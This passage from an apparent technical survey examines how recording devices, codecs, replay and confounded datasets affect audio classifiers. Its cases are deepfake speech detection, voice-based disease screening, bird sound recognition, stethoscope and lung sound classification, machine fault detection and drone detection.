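| AASIST | Guided the training | 63.5% | 13.7% |
| AASIST-L | Not used in training | 45.9% | 14.8% |
| RawNet2 | Not used in training | 25.7% | 13.2% |

The improvement extends to detectors not used in training, although AASIST-L is a lighter version of AASIST. All the speech came from ASVspoof 2019, so the results don't show how the codec would handle noisy calls. The codec also helps only if the people who send or store the audio adopt it.

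### Is speech from a neural codec still genuine?

Neural codecs create a problem that older codecs don't, because a messaging app can use one to compress a real voice, while many speech synthesisers use a codec's decoder to produce their final sound. Most of these synthesisers are proprietary, so developers often pass genuine speech through a neural codec, label the result fake, and train detectors on that instead.

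Abdullah and colleagues label real speech as genuine even after a neural codec has compressed it, because a person really spoke the words. Fake speech likewise stays fake. When they tested seven existing detectors with seven neural codecs, some of the largest losses came from the three that had learned to treat codec-compressed speech as fake. One of these had an equal error rate (EER) of 1.0% on original recordings from the Fake-or-Real collection, but an average of 51.2% after compression. The researchers attribute this to the detector labelling genuine speech as fake. That is plausible, but they report only EERs and don't separately count genuine speech labelled fake and fake speech labelled genuine.

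Their own detector, PCL-NET, learns from pairs of recordings, each consisting of an original and a compressed copy. With $z_i$ and $z_i^c$ for the network's internal descriptions of the two, training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + 0.7 \cdot \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert z_i - z_i^c \rVert_1$$

The first term penalises wrong labels for both versions. The second penalises differences between the two descriptions, which discourages the network from using traces of the codec. The table compares a version that learned from pairs made with all seven codecs with a baseline that learned only from uncompressed speech. The EERs for compressed speech are averages over the seven codecs:

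| Test data | Baseline, original | Baseline, compressed | Paired training, original | Paired training, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | 0.3% | 6.9% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| In-the-Wild | 8.3% | 23.5% | 18.0% | 23.4% |
| Fake-or-Real | 11.4% | 41.9% | 2.2% | 9.8% |

Almost all the improvement comes from Fake-or-Real. On In-the-Wild, the error on compressed speech hardly changed, while the error on original speech more than doubled. The baseline had no compressed speech in its training data, so the comparison doesn't show whether the pairing itself helped or whether compressed examples alone would have been enough.

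Pairs made with one codec sometimes worked better. When the pairs were made with only Higgs Audio V2, the EER on In-the-Wild fell to 7.3% for original speech and 19.3% for compressed speech, although the detector had not been trained on six of the seven test codecs.

A detector that ignores codec traces can also lose useful evidence. On CodecFake+, a collection that includes fakes from codec-based synthesisers, paired training with all seven codecs raised the EER from 21.8% to 31.3%, while a detector that had learned to treat codec output as fake reached 3.7%. On a second collection of such fakes, paired training lowered the EER from 29.4% to 23.1%, but the detectors trained on codec output still did better. When choosing how to label codec output, a developer therefore has to weigh missed fakes against false alarms on compressed calls.

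### Features that survive a phone call

Sukhdeve and colleagues looked for simple measurements that still distinguish real from fake speech after compression. They started with 36 features of each recording, such as its pitch, energy and spectrum. Only four differed strongly between real and fake speech in the clean training data, and all four involve the *first formant*, the lowest resonance of the throat and mouth. Its average frequency was 666 hertz in genuine speech and 553 hertz in fakes. Both frequencies are well within the range that a phone line carries.

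They trained one classifier on all 36 features and another on the four, using only clean speech. The EERs were:

| Test | 36 features | 4 formant features |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 development data, clean | 9.5% | 17.0% |
| 2021 data, uncompressed | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| G.722 | 18.2% | 22.4% |
| Opus | 20.8% | 21.8% |
| GSM | 24.1% | 22.3% |
| G.711 (A-law) | 25.0% | 23.1% |
| G.711 (μ-law) | 28.1% | 25.0% |
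| Public telephone network | 31.1% | 21.6% |
| All 2021 data | 23.5% | 22.9% |

The paper mainly compares the first and last rows, between which the EER rises by 14 points with 36 features and 5.9 points with four. The 2021 data also contain synthesis methods that were absent from training, so codecs don't account for the whole rise. The overall EER is higher than the EER on uncompressed 2021 speech by 5.5 points with 36 features and 1.3 points with four.

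The four features are more stable, but this improves accuracy on the 2021 data as a whole by only 0.6 points. They are clearly worse on clean speech, and also worse with G.722 and Opus, which keep more of the high frequencies. They are more accurate only in the narrowband phone conditions, with the largest advantage on the public telephone network.

Sukhdeve and colleagues suggest that a developer could calibrate the four-feature detector once for many channels, but the best threshold may still differ between channels even when the equal error rate is stable. Training on compressed speech also made the 36-feature classifier more stable, reducing the spread between conditions from 13.1 points to about 2. Three of the training codecs also appeared in the test, so this result may not hold for new codecs.

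### Synthetic speech through a loudspeaker

Playing synthetic speech through a loudspeaker and recording it with a second microphone adds another channel. In *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection*, Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025) built the ReplayDF dataset by re-recording genuine and synthetic speech in six languages with 109 combinations of loudspeaker and microphone. Replayed human speech still counts as genuine in this dataset, because the detector's task is to decide whether a person or a machine produced the words.

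The best detector's equal error rate rose from 4.7% on the original audio to 18.2% on the replayed audio. At a fixed threshold, almost all the extra errors were missed fakes. The detector recognised 98.3% of genuine recordings before replay and 97.7% after, but the share of fakes it recognised from four synthesisers fell from 82–100% to 41–66%.

Müller and colleagues conclude that replay removes traces that the detector needs. Background noise doesn't seem to be the main cause of the failures, because adding noise to the original audio at an SNR of 15 to 40 decibels changed accuracy on each synthesiser by about 3 points at most.

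Convolving the training speech with impulse responses measured in the replay set-ups reduced the EER on replayed speech to 11.0%, and the detector recognised between 57% and 76% of the fakes from each synthesiser. These responses came from the same set-ups as the test recordings, so detection would probably improve less on speech replayed through an unfamiliar loudspeaker.

Replay can also cause the opposite error. Müller and colleagues note that detectors trained on some older collections learn to associate poor sound with fakes, and then label nearly all replayed speech fake. The same network trained on ASVspoof 2019 had an EER of 34.7% on ReplayDF, but its accuracy at the usual threshold was only 55.1%. Half the recordings are genuine, so a threshold chosen for this test would have given an accuracy of 65.3%. With training on the more varied ASVspoof 5 data, the EER still rose from 12.5%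 on the original audio to 34.8% after replay.

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReplayFactor*, trained a detector to judge separately whether a person or a machine produced the speech and whether someone replayed it. They also recorded a Chinese collection with 22 synthesisers, nine loudspeakers and ten recording devices. The detector did worse on new devices than on new synthesisers. It correctly labelled 97.0% of replayed fakes from new synthesisers, 83.0% of those from new devices, and 73.8% when both were new.

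A simpler network, trained only to sort speech into four classes (human or synthetic, each replayed or not), did almost as well on new devices, at 82.6%. The new design helped more with a smaller training set, EchoFake, where it reduced the EER in unfamiliar conditions from 7.3% to 3.1%. But when He and colleagues tested the EchoFake version on ReplayDF, its F1 score for replayed fakes was only 40.3%. (The F1 score combines missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect detector scores 100%.)

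### Telling a loudspeaker from a microphone

Voice assistants also need to detect replays of real speech, because someone could secretly record the owner and play the recording back. The trace a replay leaves is itself an effect of the channel. The loudspeaker and the microphone each shift the bands of the spectrogram by roughly constant amounts, and the detector receives only the sum, so a new microphone that weakens the treble can look like a loudspeaker that does the same. He et al. found that two loudspeakers weakened frequencies above 4,000 hertz in different ways, and that smart glasses tended to distort the spectrum more than phones did. A detector therefore can't rely on one fixed pattern as the sign of a replay.

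Neri and Virtanen (2025), in *Impact of Microphone Array Mismatches to Learning-based Replay Speech Detection*, trained a replay detector on recordings from one microphone array and tested it on recordings from two others. All three arrays recorded simultaneously in one room, so the speech and the surroundings were the same.

The detector did better on other microphones of the same array, but on microphones from different arrays its equal error rate (EER) reached 50% or more, no better than guessing. (The paper swaps the terms "inter-device" and "intra-device" when it describes these results, but its examples and abstract make clear that the failures were between arrays.) The microphones of one array also differed noticeably from one another, with spectral peaks at different frequencies, and that array had the worst results on average.

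Using two microphones at once reduced errors when training and testing used the same microphones, but large differences between microphone arrays still caused failures. One array also recorded at 16,000 samples a second while the others used 44,100, so the arrays differed in more than their microphones.

Neri and Virtanen then continued training the detector on recordings from the new array. With at least ten minutes of recordings, it did as well as a detector trained only on that array. Ten minutes is a modest amount of data for a manufacturer, but each new array needs its own labeled recordings of both live and replayed speech.

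## When does a model learn the recording conditions instead of the sound?

In the cases so far, the channel mostly damaged the evidence a model needs. It can also add misleading evidence if the classes in the training data were recorded under different conditions. The model may then rely on a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably in other data.

Suppose researchers want to detect an illness from the voice. They record 1,000 patients and 1,000 healthy speakers, but the clinic that sees most of the patients uses phone X, and the university that recruits most of the healthy speakers uses phone Y:

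| | Phone X | Phone Y |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 900 | 100 |
| Healthy speakers | 100 | 900 |

A model that recognises only the phone, and labels everyone on phone X a patient, classifies 900 people in each group correctly. Its accuracy is 90%, although it has learned nothing about the illness. Testing it on a random fifth of the recordings, held out from training, doesn't reveal the problem. About 90% of the test patients also used phone X, so the model's test accuracy is about 90% too.

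Now suppose the phone no longer has anything to do with the illness, and a share $p$ of both groups uses phone X. The model is right about that share of the patients and about the remaining share of the healthy speakers:

$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,p + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1-p) = 50\%$$

This is no better than guessing, whatever the value of $p$.

The same can happen when the illness really does change the voice. Suppose the voice alone gives the right answer for 70% of the people in each group, on either phone. If someone on phone X sounds healthy, the probability that they are a patient is still

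$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.3}{0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.7} \approx 79\%$$

On these data, the best decision is therefore always to predict the label that the phone indicates. A model that weighs both cues perfectly makes the same decisions as one that ignores the voice, so its accuracy also falls to 50% later, when a model that used only the voice would reach 70%.

Statisticians call this *confounding*. Where people were recruited is related to both their illness and their phone, so the phone predicts the illness though the two are not directly linked. *Comparator Loss* (2025), a paper on measuring the severity of speech disorders, describes real data with this problem. The patients recorded themselves through a website, while healthy volunteers recorded under more controlled conditions. Comparisons between two groups of patients are safer, because both groups used the website.

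### How easily can a model recognise a phone?

A shortcut matters only if a model can learn it, and the phone used to make a recording is easy to recognise. In *POLIPHONE*, Salvi, Leonzio and colleagues (2024) played the same speech, music and everyday sounds to 20 smartphone models in an anechoic room, then trained a network to identify the phone from one-second clips. No speaker appeared in both the training and test data, so the network couldn't succeed by remembering voices.

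At 44,100 samples a second, Salvi and colleagues' classifier correctly identified the phone used to record the audio almost every time, compared with 5% for guessing. With only a tenth of the training data, roughly half a minute of audio per phone, accuracy was about 5% lower. At 16,000 samples a second, the usual rate for speech models, accuracy was still 92%. The researchers had already evened out the volume and compressed the peaks, so differences in loudness can't explain much of this accuracy.

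Some phones had obvious peculiarities. Two Xiaomi models recorded nothing above 8,000 hertz, and a Motorola model replaced the gaps between words with digital silence. A network trained on everyday sounds also recognised the phones from speech and music, with an average accuracy above 86%, so the cues it used depend little on what the phone records. However, Salvi and colleagues used only one phone of each model, so the network may have recognised individual phones rather than models.

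These results show that the information is available, but researchers have to check in each dataset whether a model trained for another task uses it.

### COVID-19 screening before and after matching

During the pandemic, many researchers trained classifiers to detect COVID-19 from coughs and speech. They usually reported their results as the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that a random infected person gets a higher score than a random uninfected one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022), in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, counted 93 papers on such classifiers by July 2022, 44 of which reported an AUC or similar score above 0.90.

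Researchers collected recordings from 67,842 people with a laboratory test result, 23,514 of them positive. Many had taken the test because they had symptoms, which made the correlation between symptoms and infection much stronger among the participants (0.66) than in the general population (about 0.15).

In one study, the best classifier for detecting infection from a spoken sentence had an AUC of 0.846 with a random split. The researchers then built a test set of 907 infected and 907 uninfected people, with equal numbers of each in every combination of recruitment channel, age band, gender and six yes-or-no symptom variables. On this set the AUC was 0.619. Matching the training data in a similar way raised it only to 0.635, so the classifier learned little else from the audio even when symptoms no longer helped it predict infection.

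In this case, the classifier relied mainly on symptoms rather than the phone. In a test set that imitated the general population, the audio classifier had an AUC of 0.733, while a model given only answers about symptoms and personal details had 0.757. A cough can be a real effect of COVID-19, but people can report one without a recording.

The remaining AUC of 0.619 could come from a faint trace of the infection in the voice, from symptoms that people didn't report, or from where and how they recorded. Matching did not cover the recording device or the room. To look for such hidden factors, Coppock and colleagues replaced each infected person's acoustic features with those of the most similar uninfected person, which should contain no trace of COVID-19. A simpler classifier's AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.55, still above the 0.50 expected by chance. This suggests that something other than the infection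 also predicts the label, though Coppock and colleagues don't regard the result as conclusive.

### Detecting Alzheimer's disease without speech

The evidence for a recording shortcut is more direct in the Pitt corpus, a widely used collection in which people with and without Alzheimer's disease describe a picture. In *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) trained a speech model on whole recordings and then only on the parts without speech. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but responded to its trainer's body language. No participant's recordings were in both the training and test data, so the model couldn't do well just by recognising people.

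| Data | Whole recording | Parts without speech |
|---|---|---|
| Pitt, original | 97.2% | 98.9% |
| Pitt, with noise reduced and volume normalised | 82.0% | 63.1% |
| ADReSS | 80.7% | 56.7% |
| ADReSSo | 77.7% | 61.3% |
| Mandarin recordings | 81.0% | 57.3% |

ADReSS and ADReSSo were drawn from the Pitt corpus for two research challenges. According to *Alzheimer's Dementia Recognition through Spontaneous Speech* (2020), the ADReSS organisers matched the groups for age and gender. They also removed steady noise and normalised the volume to control for recording differences such as microphone placement.

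The background sound in the original recordings was enough to identify almost every patient. Liu and colleagues attribute this to noise and other features of the recording environment, but they don't establish why the background sound differed between the groups.

Silence can also reflect a real symptom, because people with dementia often pause to search for words. *Transcript-Free Lightweight Detection of Alzheimer's Disease from Spontaneous Speech* (2026) found that pauses in the Pitt recordings tended to be longer for patients. However, pauses are unlikely to explain the 98.9%. Liu and colleagues joined all the silent parts of a recording and used the first 35 seconds, which removed direct evidence of each pause's length. The joins might still contain some of that information, but the same method performed close to chance on the Mandarin recordings.

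A model trained on the participants' speech and tested on the interviewers' speech from the same sessions identified the participant's diagnosis with 83.1% accuracy, compared with 64.1% in Mandarin. Shared background noise could explain this, but interviewers may also speak differently to someone with dementia. *Recognizing Dementia from Neuropsychological Tests with State Space Models* (2025) also found a lot of information about dementia in interviewers' speech. Adding silence to the speech raised its AUC by 10–15% in two-class classification. The paper attributes the gain to hesitation, but silent segments contain both the pause and the sound of the room, so the gain alone doesn't show which of them helped.

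Removing noise doesn't guarantee a better model. Sun, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaner Speech, Weaker Generalization*, trained models on original and cleaned versions of the Pitt recordings and tested them on the Lu corpus, which has different participants and recording conditions. Models trained on the cleaned versions often did better on their own test data but worse on Lu, where models trained on the original recordings did best. Lu has only 56 recordings, so small differences there mean little.

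In Sun and colleagues' tests, the original recordings also gave no advantage over the cleaned ones on the Pitt corpus itself, although they did in Liu and colleagues' tests. Sun and colleagues left the pretrained part of their main model unchanged, while Liu and colleagues trained theirs further on the Pitt data, and this extra training may have made it easier for the model to pick up the noise.

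### Silence at the start of a recording

A shortcut can also come from how people prepare the data. In the ASVspoof 2019 recordings, genuine speech tends to begin and end with longer silences than fake speech. Developers of speech synthesisers usually trim these silences from their training data, so the synthesised speech starts almost at once.

In *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) gave a small network only the length of the silence at the start of each recording. That number alone was enough for the network to detect spoofed speech fairly accurately, with an equal error rate of 15.1%.

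Three networks were trained with and without silence to test whether full detectors depend on it. Their error rates were between 5.9% and 8.3% with the silences in place, and between 26.3% and 27.3% after trimming. For RawNet2, an official baseline of the 2021 challenge, trimming raised the error rate from 3.6% to 15.5%. Another network, trained with silences, had an error rate of 7.4% on the original test recordings and 35.3% on trimmed versions.

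Trimming removes both the length and the sound of the silence, so these tests can't separate their effects. Müller and colleagues consider the sound fair evidence, because a synthesiser may not imitate a microphone's faint noise convincingly. Length is much weaker evidence, because a forger can add silence. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing*, found that genuine and fake speech differ in both the proportion and the content of silence, and they describe attacks that work by adding silence.

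The size of this shortcut depends on the dataset. *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* (2026) cites an analysis by Xiao and colleagues of the internal features of two speech models. Differences related to silence explained 13–14% of the contrast between genuine and fake speech on ASVspoof 2019, but at most 0.5% on In-the-Wild, which contains online recordings. A detector that relies on silence would therefore lose much of its evidence on In-the-Wild.

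### Recent audits of voice-based health tests

Other collections have the same problem as the Pitt corpus. In *On using the UA-Speech and TORGO databases* (2022), Schu, Janbakhshi and Kodrasi showed that most classifiers for dysarthria, a disorder of speech movements, did at least as well on the non-speech parts of those two collections as on the speech.

Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, extended this check to five collections. They trained the same simple classifier on features from full recordings and from the parts without speech. The scores are weighted F1 scores, which average the F1 scores of the classes according to their size:

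| Collection | What the classifier predicts | Full recording | Parts without speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Depression | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| NeuroVoz | Parkinson's disease | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| UCLASS | Place of recording | 0.85 | 0.89 |

UCLASS contains only recordings of people who stutter, so researchers used it to test whether audio reveals where it was recorded. They found that it does, even without speech.

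The results for the illnesses are less uniform. The silent parts worked as well as full recordings for dysarthria and depression, but not for Parkinson's disease with these features. The depression scores are less impressive than they look because about three-quarters of the participants aren't depressed, so a model that labelled everyone "not depressed" would score about 0.66. TORGO has only 15 speakers, so a test on a fifth of them involves about three people. Jouaiti and Ma don't claim that confounding explains all the accuracy, or that they have found its exact sources.

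Age can be a stronger shortcut for a classifier than the recording conditions. *Demographic Confounding in Voice-Based Parkinson Disease Screening* (Shukla, Naliyatthaliyazchayil and colleagues, 2026) audited the Bridge2AI Voice data from five clinical sites in the United States and Canada. The participants with Parkinson's were on average 27.5 years older than the healthy ones. All 62 Canadians in the comparison had the disease, so a classifier could also identify patients by anything typical of the Canadian recordings.

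| Participants | AUC, audio model | AUC, age only |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.843 | 0.875 |
| Ages 60 to 80 | 0.787 | 0.568 |
| Ages 60 to 80, audio model trained only on this group | 0.798 | 0.555 |
| United States, ages 60 to 80, 28 pairs matched on age and sex | 0.760 | 0.504 |

The audio model's AUC for all US participants aged 60 to 80 was 0.726, which Shukla and colleagues consider the least confounded estimate. These groups are small, and the 95% interval for the matched pairs runs from 0.63 to 0.88. But the audio model clearly outperformed age alone in the matched pairs, so it seems to have learned something about the disease as well.

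The researchers also applied the model to an earlier release of the data, with spectrograms calculated differently, and the AUC fell to 0.618. They attribute the drop to the spectrograms, since the later release contains almost all the same people. But the earlier release had 381 people without Parkinson's, while the original test had only 147 healthy speakers. At least 234 of the 381 were therefore new, and some may have had other voice problems that made the task harder.

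### How to check for a shortcut

If researchers know which phone each person used, they can start by calculating accuracy separately for each combination of phone and diagnosis, which requires no new recordings. In the worked case, the model that predicts the diagnosis from the phone is right about every patient on phone X and wrong about every patient on phone Y. The overall accuracy of 90% hides this because nine times as many patients used phone X as phone Y.

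Another check is to try predicting the label without the evidence that should matter, using only background sound or only the speaker's age. If this works, a shortcut exists, though a particular model may not use it. A shortcut may also exist when the test fails. For example, a phone that inserts digital silence between words leaves no background noise to analyse, but its frequency response still alters the recorded speech.

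Researchers can also train a small classifier to identify the device from the main model's internal features. They should do this separately for patients and healthy speakers, because illness and phone are correlated. In the worked case, even a model that had learned only the illness, and learned it perfectly, would let the classifier guess the phone with 90% accuracy. Within one group, everyone has the same diagnosis, so the diagnosis can't help identify the phone. The score should weight both phones equally, because always answering "phone Y" is right for 90% of the healthy speakers.

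Matching removes the link from the data itself, but keeping 100 people from each of the four combinations leaves only 400 of the original 2,000. Researchers can instead keep everyone and count each person in the two small groups nine times as much, but those 200 people then account for half the total weight. Coppock and colleagues recommend planning for matching during recruitment, when it excludes fewer participants.

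Holding out a whole site tests the model on a room and devices that weren't in its training data, but the site must have both patients and healthy speakers. The Canadian part of the Bridge2AI comparison doesn't have both, so it can't be used to test whether a model separates them. A model that relies on the shortcut can also do well on the test if the new site records its patients on phone X too.

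Most of these checks depend on records of who used which device and where. *Separating Voice from Age in COPD Screening* (2026), on detecting a chronic lung disease, found a signal in the voice after matching for age. It names differences in device, room or operator as the leading alternative explanation, but the published data lack the information needed to test this.

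## What happens to wildlife, stethoscope and machine-sound classifiers in new settings?

When a classifier for bird calls, lung sounds or failing machines moves to a new setting, other conditions usually change along with the recording channel. The new microphone may be farther from the source, the background may be louder, more sounds may overlap, and some classes may become rarer. Most tests in these fields measure the combined effect of these changes, so they don't show how much of the drop in performance comes from the recording device.

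### Birds: from one singer to a whole forest

Bird classifiers are trained mostly on *focal recordings*, in which a person aims a directional microphone at one bird and names the species. Volunteers have uploaded more than 750,000 recordings of over 10,000 species to the website Xeno-Canto, according to *BIRB*, a test of bird-sound models by Hamer, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023). But conservationists mostly want to analyse *soundscapes*, which unattended recorders capture with microphones that pick up sound from all directions.

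If a bird sings 10 metres from a person but 80 metres from an unattended recorder, its direct sound is 18 decibels weaker at the recorder, while the wind may be equally loud in both places. Air also absorbs high frequencies more than low ones, so a distant bird can sound as if it was recorded with a dull microphone. At dawn, several species may sing at once, so a model that learned to choose one species per recording has to decide separately whether each is present.

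The labels differ too. A Xeno-Canto label names the main species in a file but not when it sings, so a short clip from it may contain only wind. In soundscape test data, experts mark each call.

In *BirdSet*, Rauch, Schwinger and colleagues (2024) combined about 520,000 recordings for training with more than 400 hours of soundscapes from eight sites for testing. They point out that many earlier studies used Xeno-Canto recordings for both training and testing. Such a test doesn't measure how well a classifier handles the change from those recordings to soundscapes in the field.

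A change in class frequencies alone can make a model look much worse. Suppose a detector finds 90% of the clips that contain a certain species and wrongly reports the species in 1% of the others. If a fifth of the test clips contain the species, 96% of the detector's reports are correct. In a forest where only one clip in 200 contains it, 31% are correct, even with the same microphone and detector.

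To limit this effect, Hamer and colleagues use the AUC, which doesn't depend on how rare a species is. In their search task, a model receives one to 16 example calls of a species and ranks all the clips in a collection by how well they match. For each region, one collection comes from Xeno-Canto and another from soundscapes. A lower AUC on the soundscapes can't come from rarity alone, though it may partly reflect which other species are singing there.

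The researchers also withheld every species in their Hawaiian, Colombian and Costa Rican soundscapes from training, so they could test how models handle unfamiliar species. They kept only ten training recordings of each species in their New York soundscapes, to imitate rare birds.

*Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) describes models that each learn only the species in their own test region, so unfamiliar species can't explain their errors. The remaining performance gap still combines the effects of the recorder, distance, noise, overlapping calls and class frequencies.

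BirdCLEF, a regular competition that supplied many of these soundscapes, also uses Xeno-Canto for training and soundscapes for testing. Rauch and colleagues note that its data and metrics vary between editions, so a higher winning score in a later year doesn't necessarily mean models lose less accuracy in the field.

None of these tests isolates the effect of the recording device. To measure it, researchers would have to run a directional microphone and an unattended recorder side by side, as Mesaros and colleagues did with four devices in cities.

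### Heart and lungs: the stethoscope and where it goes

Electronic stethoscopes differ in their sensors as well as their software. *Stethoscope-guided Supervised Contrastive Learning for Cross-domain Adaptation on Respiratory Sound Classification* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2023) describes the four devices used to record ICBHI, a widely used collection of lung sounds. One has a piezoelectric sensor, which turns pressure into voltage and suits low sounds such as heart murmurs. Two have condenser microphones, which suit higher sounds such as wheezes, and the fourth has a dynamic microphone, which suits the middle range.

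The mix of stethoscopes differs between the training and test sets in the standard split of the ICBHI data. The piezoelectric stethoscope supplied 1% of the training recordings but 17% of the test recordings, while the dynamic-microphone stethoscope supplied 594 training recordings and no test recordings. Kim and colleagues found that a trained model's internal features for the test recordings clustered by stethoscope. The clusters could also reflect differences between the patients recorded with each device.

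Where the stethoscope is placed on the chest matters as much as the device. Doctors usually listen to the heart at the upper right, upper left and lower left edges of the breastbone, and at the heart's tip. *Still's murmur*, a harmless murmur in children, is loudest at the lower left edge, according to *Automated identification of innocent Still's murmur using a convolutional neural network*. If a new clinic records only at the upper right, the recording may contain little of the murmur, even though the stethoscope is identical and the child's diagnosis is the same.

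A comparison with human listeners comes closer to isolating the device's effect. In *Comparison of Auscultation Quality Using Contemporary Digital Stethoscopes*, listeners used two models on the same 25 patients, at the same four places. The odds of hearing a murmur with the 3M Littmann CORE were 0.32 times those with the Eko DUO. If listeners heard a murmur in 50% of cases with the Eko, for example, they would hear one in about 24% with the Littmann. Only one patient had known valve disease, so hearing more murmurs doesn't necessarily mean hearing them correctly. The result also may not apply to a classifier.

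Jeong, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *iMedic*, tested a classifier across devices at a children's hospital in Seoul. They recorded the lungs of 707 children with a Littmann CORE. For 195 children, they also pressed an iPhone 13 to the same four places straight afterwards. The classifier labels clips of about three seconds as normal or abnormal. After training on stethoscope clips alone, it gave these results:

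| Measure | Stethoscope clips | iPhone clips |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal clips it recognised | 87.8% | 86.3% |
| Normal clips it recognised | 86.8% | 69.3% |
| Average of the two | 87.3% | 77.8% |
| F1 score | 0.87 | 0.68 |

Almost all the loss is on normal clips, where false alarms rise from about 13 to 31 per 100. Parents who used such a model at home would take many more healthy children to the doctor.

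Class frequencies affect the F1 score here but not the first three rows. About 47% of the stethoscope clips were abnormal, compared with 32% of the phone clips. If the classifier had kept its stethoscope error rates on the phone clips, this difference alone would have lowered its F1 score to about 0.81. The smaller share of abnormal clips therefore explains somewhat less than a third of the drop in F1, and a higher rate of false alarms explains the rest.

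Part of the gap may also arise because phone clips are harder to classify. A classifier trained only on phone clips averaged 80.4% on them, compared with 77.8% after training on stethoscope clips. Results varied by several points between repetitions, so the phone-trained classifier was not clearly better. But it had only about a tenth as many clips to learn from. Training on both kinds raised the average on phone clips to 85.4%, so the phone does capture most of the necessary information.

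This test nearly isolates the effect of the device, because the hospital and the recording positions on the chest stayed the same. But the phone recordings came from a smaller group of children whose families had agreed to them. Jeong and colleagues also split the data at random, so both results may be too high if clips from one child ended up in both the training and test data.

### Machines: when a new speed sounds like a fault

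Factories can easily record working machines, but faults are rare and take many forms. Fault detectors therefore often learn only from normal sounds and report anything that differs from them. Task 2 of the DCASE challenge has tested this approach every year since 2020.

Nishida, Harada and colleagues (2026), in *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2026 Challenge Task 2*, describe a simple detector that the organisers supply as a baseline. It is an *autoencoder*, a network that learns to reproduce its own input. The input $\psi_k$ consists of five consecutive frames of a log-mel spectrogram with 128 bands, or 640 numbers. With $r(\psi_k)$ for the network's reproduction and $K$ for the number of such inputs in a clip, the anomaly score is the average squared error:

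$$A = \frac{1}{640\,K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert \psi_k - r(\psi_k) \rVert_2^2$$

The network has learned to reproduce only normal sounds, so a rattling bearing should produce a large reconstruction error, but a healthy fan running at an unfamiliar speed can too.

For each type of machine, the training data contain 990 clips from the source domain and only ten from the target domain, which has different operating conditions or background noise. The test doesn't reveal which domain a clip belongs to, and one threshold has to work for both. On the seven types of machine that teams could use for development, the baseline had these AUCs:

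| Machine | Source domain | Target domain |
|---|---|---|
| Toy car | 75.6% | 37.9% |
| Toy car, simulated recording | 69.6% | 61.2% |
| Gearbox, simulated recording | 68.2% | 49.8% |
| Valve, simulated recording | 67.7% | 68.8% |
| Slide rail, simulated recording | 67.3% | 45.1% |
| Bearing, simulated recording | 62.3% | 59.6% |
| Fan | 61.5% | 46.9% |

Both columns use the same faulty clips, so the difference between them comes entirely from how the detector scores the normal clips. For the toy car, 37.9% means that a healthy car in the target domain gets a higher anomaly score than a faulty one about 62% of the time.

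The 2026 challenge concentrated on noise. In 2025, the organisers had offered extra recordings of either the machine without noise or the noise alone (*Description and Discussion on DCASE 2025 Challenge Task 2*, 2025). A factory can make these only if it can stop the noise or the machine. In 2026, every clip instead came from two microphones, one near the machine and one farther away, where the background is relatively louder.

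The final test used five new types of machine, including a sander and a sewing machine, so teams couldn't tune their systems on faulty examples of them. DCASE combined the AUCs for both domains and a measure of performance at low false-alarm rates into one score. The best system scored 70.2, the best system from any other team 65.5, and the baseline 59.8. More than 100 submitted systems scored below the baseline.

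The winning team used the far microphone as a reference for the noise, according to MERL (2026), the research laboratory that employs the team. They trained a network on simulated pairs of noisy signals to produce the features of the clean sound, then looked for anomalies in those features. We can't tell from the combined score whether the system won because its performance dropped less in the target domain or because it did better in both domains.

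Good results on the development machines were a poor guide to results on the final test. One system had an AUC of 92.0% on fans, compared with the baseline's 54.2%, but came 140th overall. Thresholds were another weakness. The system in 29th place ranked clips fairly well, but its threshold was so low that it reported a fault in every clip from all five machines.

Nishida and colleagues list microphone arrangement among the possible causes of a domain shift, but in these tests they kept it the same for all recordings of a given machine type. The results therefore show the effects of changes in speed, load and noise, but not of replacing a microphone. A new microphone would probably raise the baseline's error too, since even a constant offset in a few bands makes every frame unlike the training data.

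### Drones near the front line

*Acoustic UAV Detection in Battlefield Scenarios* (Vilhurin, Sydorskyi and Shevtsov, 2026) studies drone detection in Ukraine, a problem that combines noise, domain shift and imprecise labels. The recordings come from two kinds of device. One is mounted on communication towers, 10 to 40 metres up, and records long-range drones, jets, helicopters and propeller aircraft. The other stands about a metre above the ground near the front line, among speech, music and machinery, and records small drones.

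The goal was to detect small drones, but only 441 of the roughly 68,000 clips in the main training set contained one. The labels are *weak*, meaning each applies to a whole nine-second clip without marking when a drone is audible.

The training clips came from field tests away from combat. The researchers used winter recordings from field tests and combat zones to choose between versions of the model, and spring recordings from new places in combat zones for the final test. In the table, each row from the third onwards adds one change to the row above. *Precision* is the share of reported drones that are real, and *recall* is the share of real drones that the model reports:

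| Training | F1, winter | F1, spring | Precision, spring | Recall, spring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground recordings only | 17.0% | 17.4% | 87.7% | 9.7% |
| Ground and tower recordings | 91.4% | 49.8% | 88.8% | 34.6% |
| Averaging several versions of the network | 96.2% | 59.7% | 87.2% | 45.3% |
| Mixing noise into the clips | 83.2% | 75.6% | 74.4% | 76.9% |
| Hiding part of the loudest passage | 90.6% | 75.2% | 78.1% | 72.5% |
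| Learned filters across frequency | 96.1% | 77.8% | 92.7% | 67.1% |
| Larger training set | 97.7% | 77.1% | 90.9% | 67.0% |

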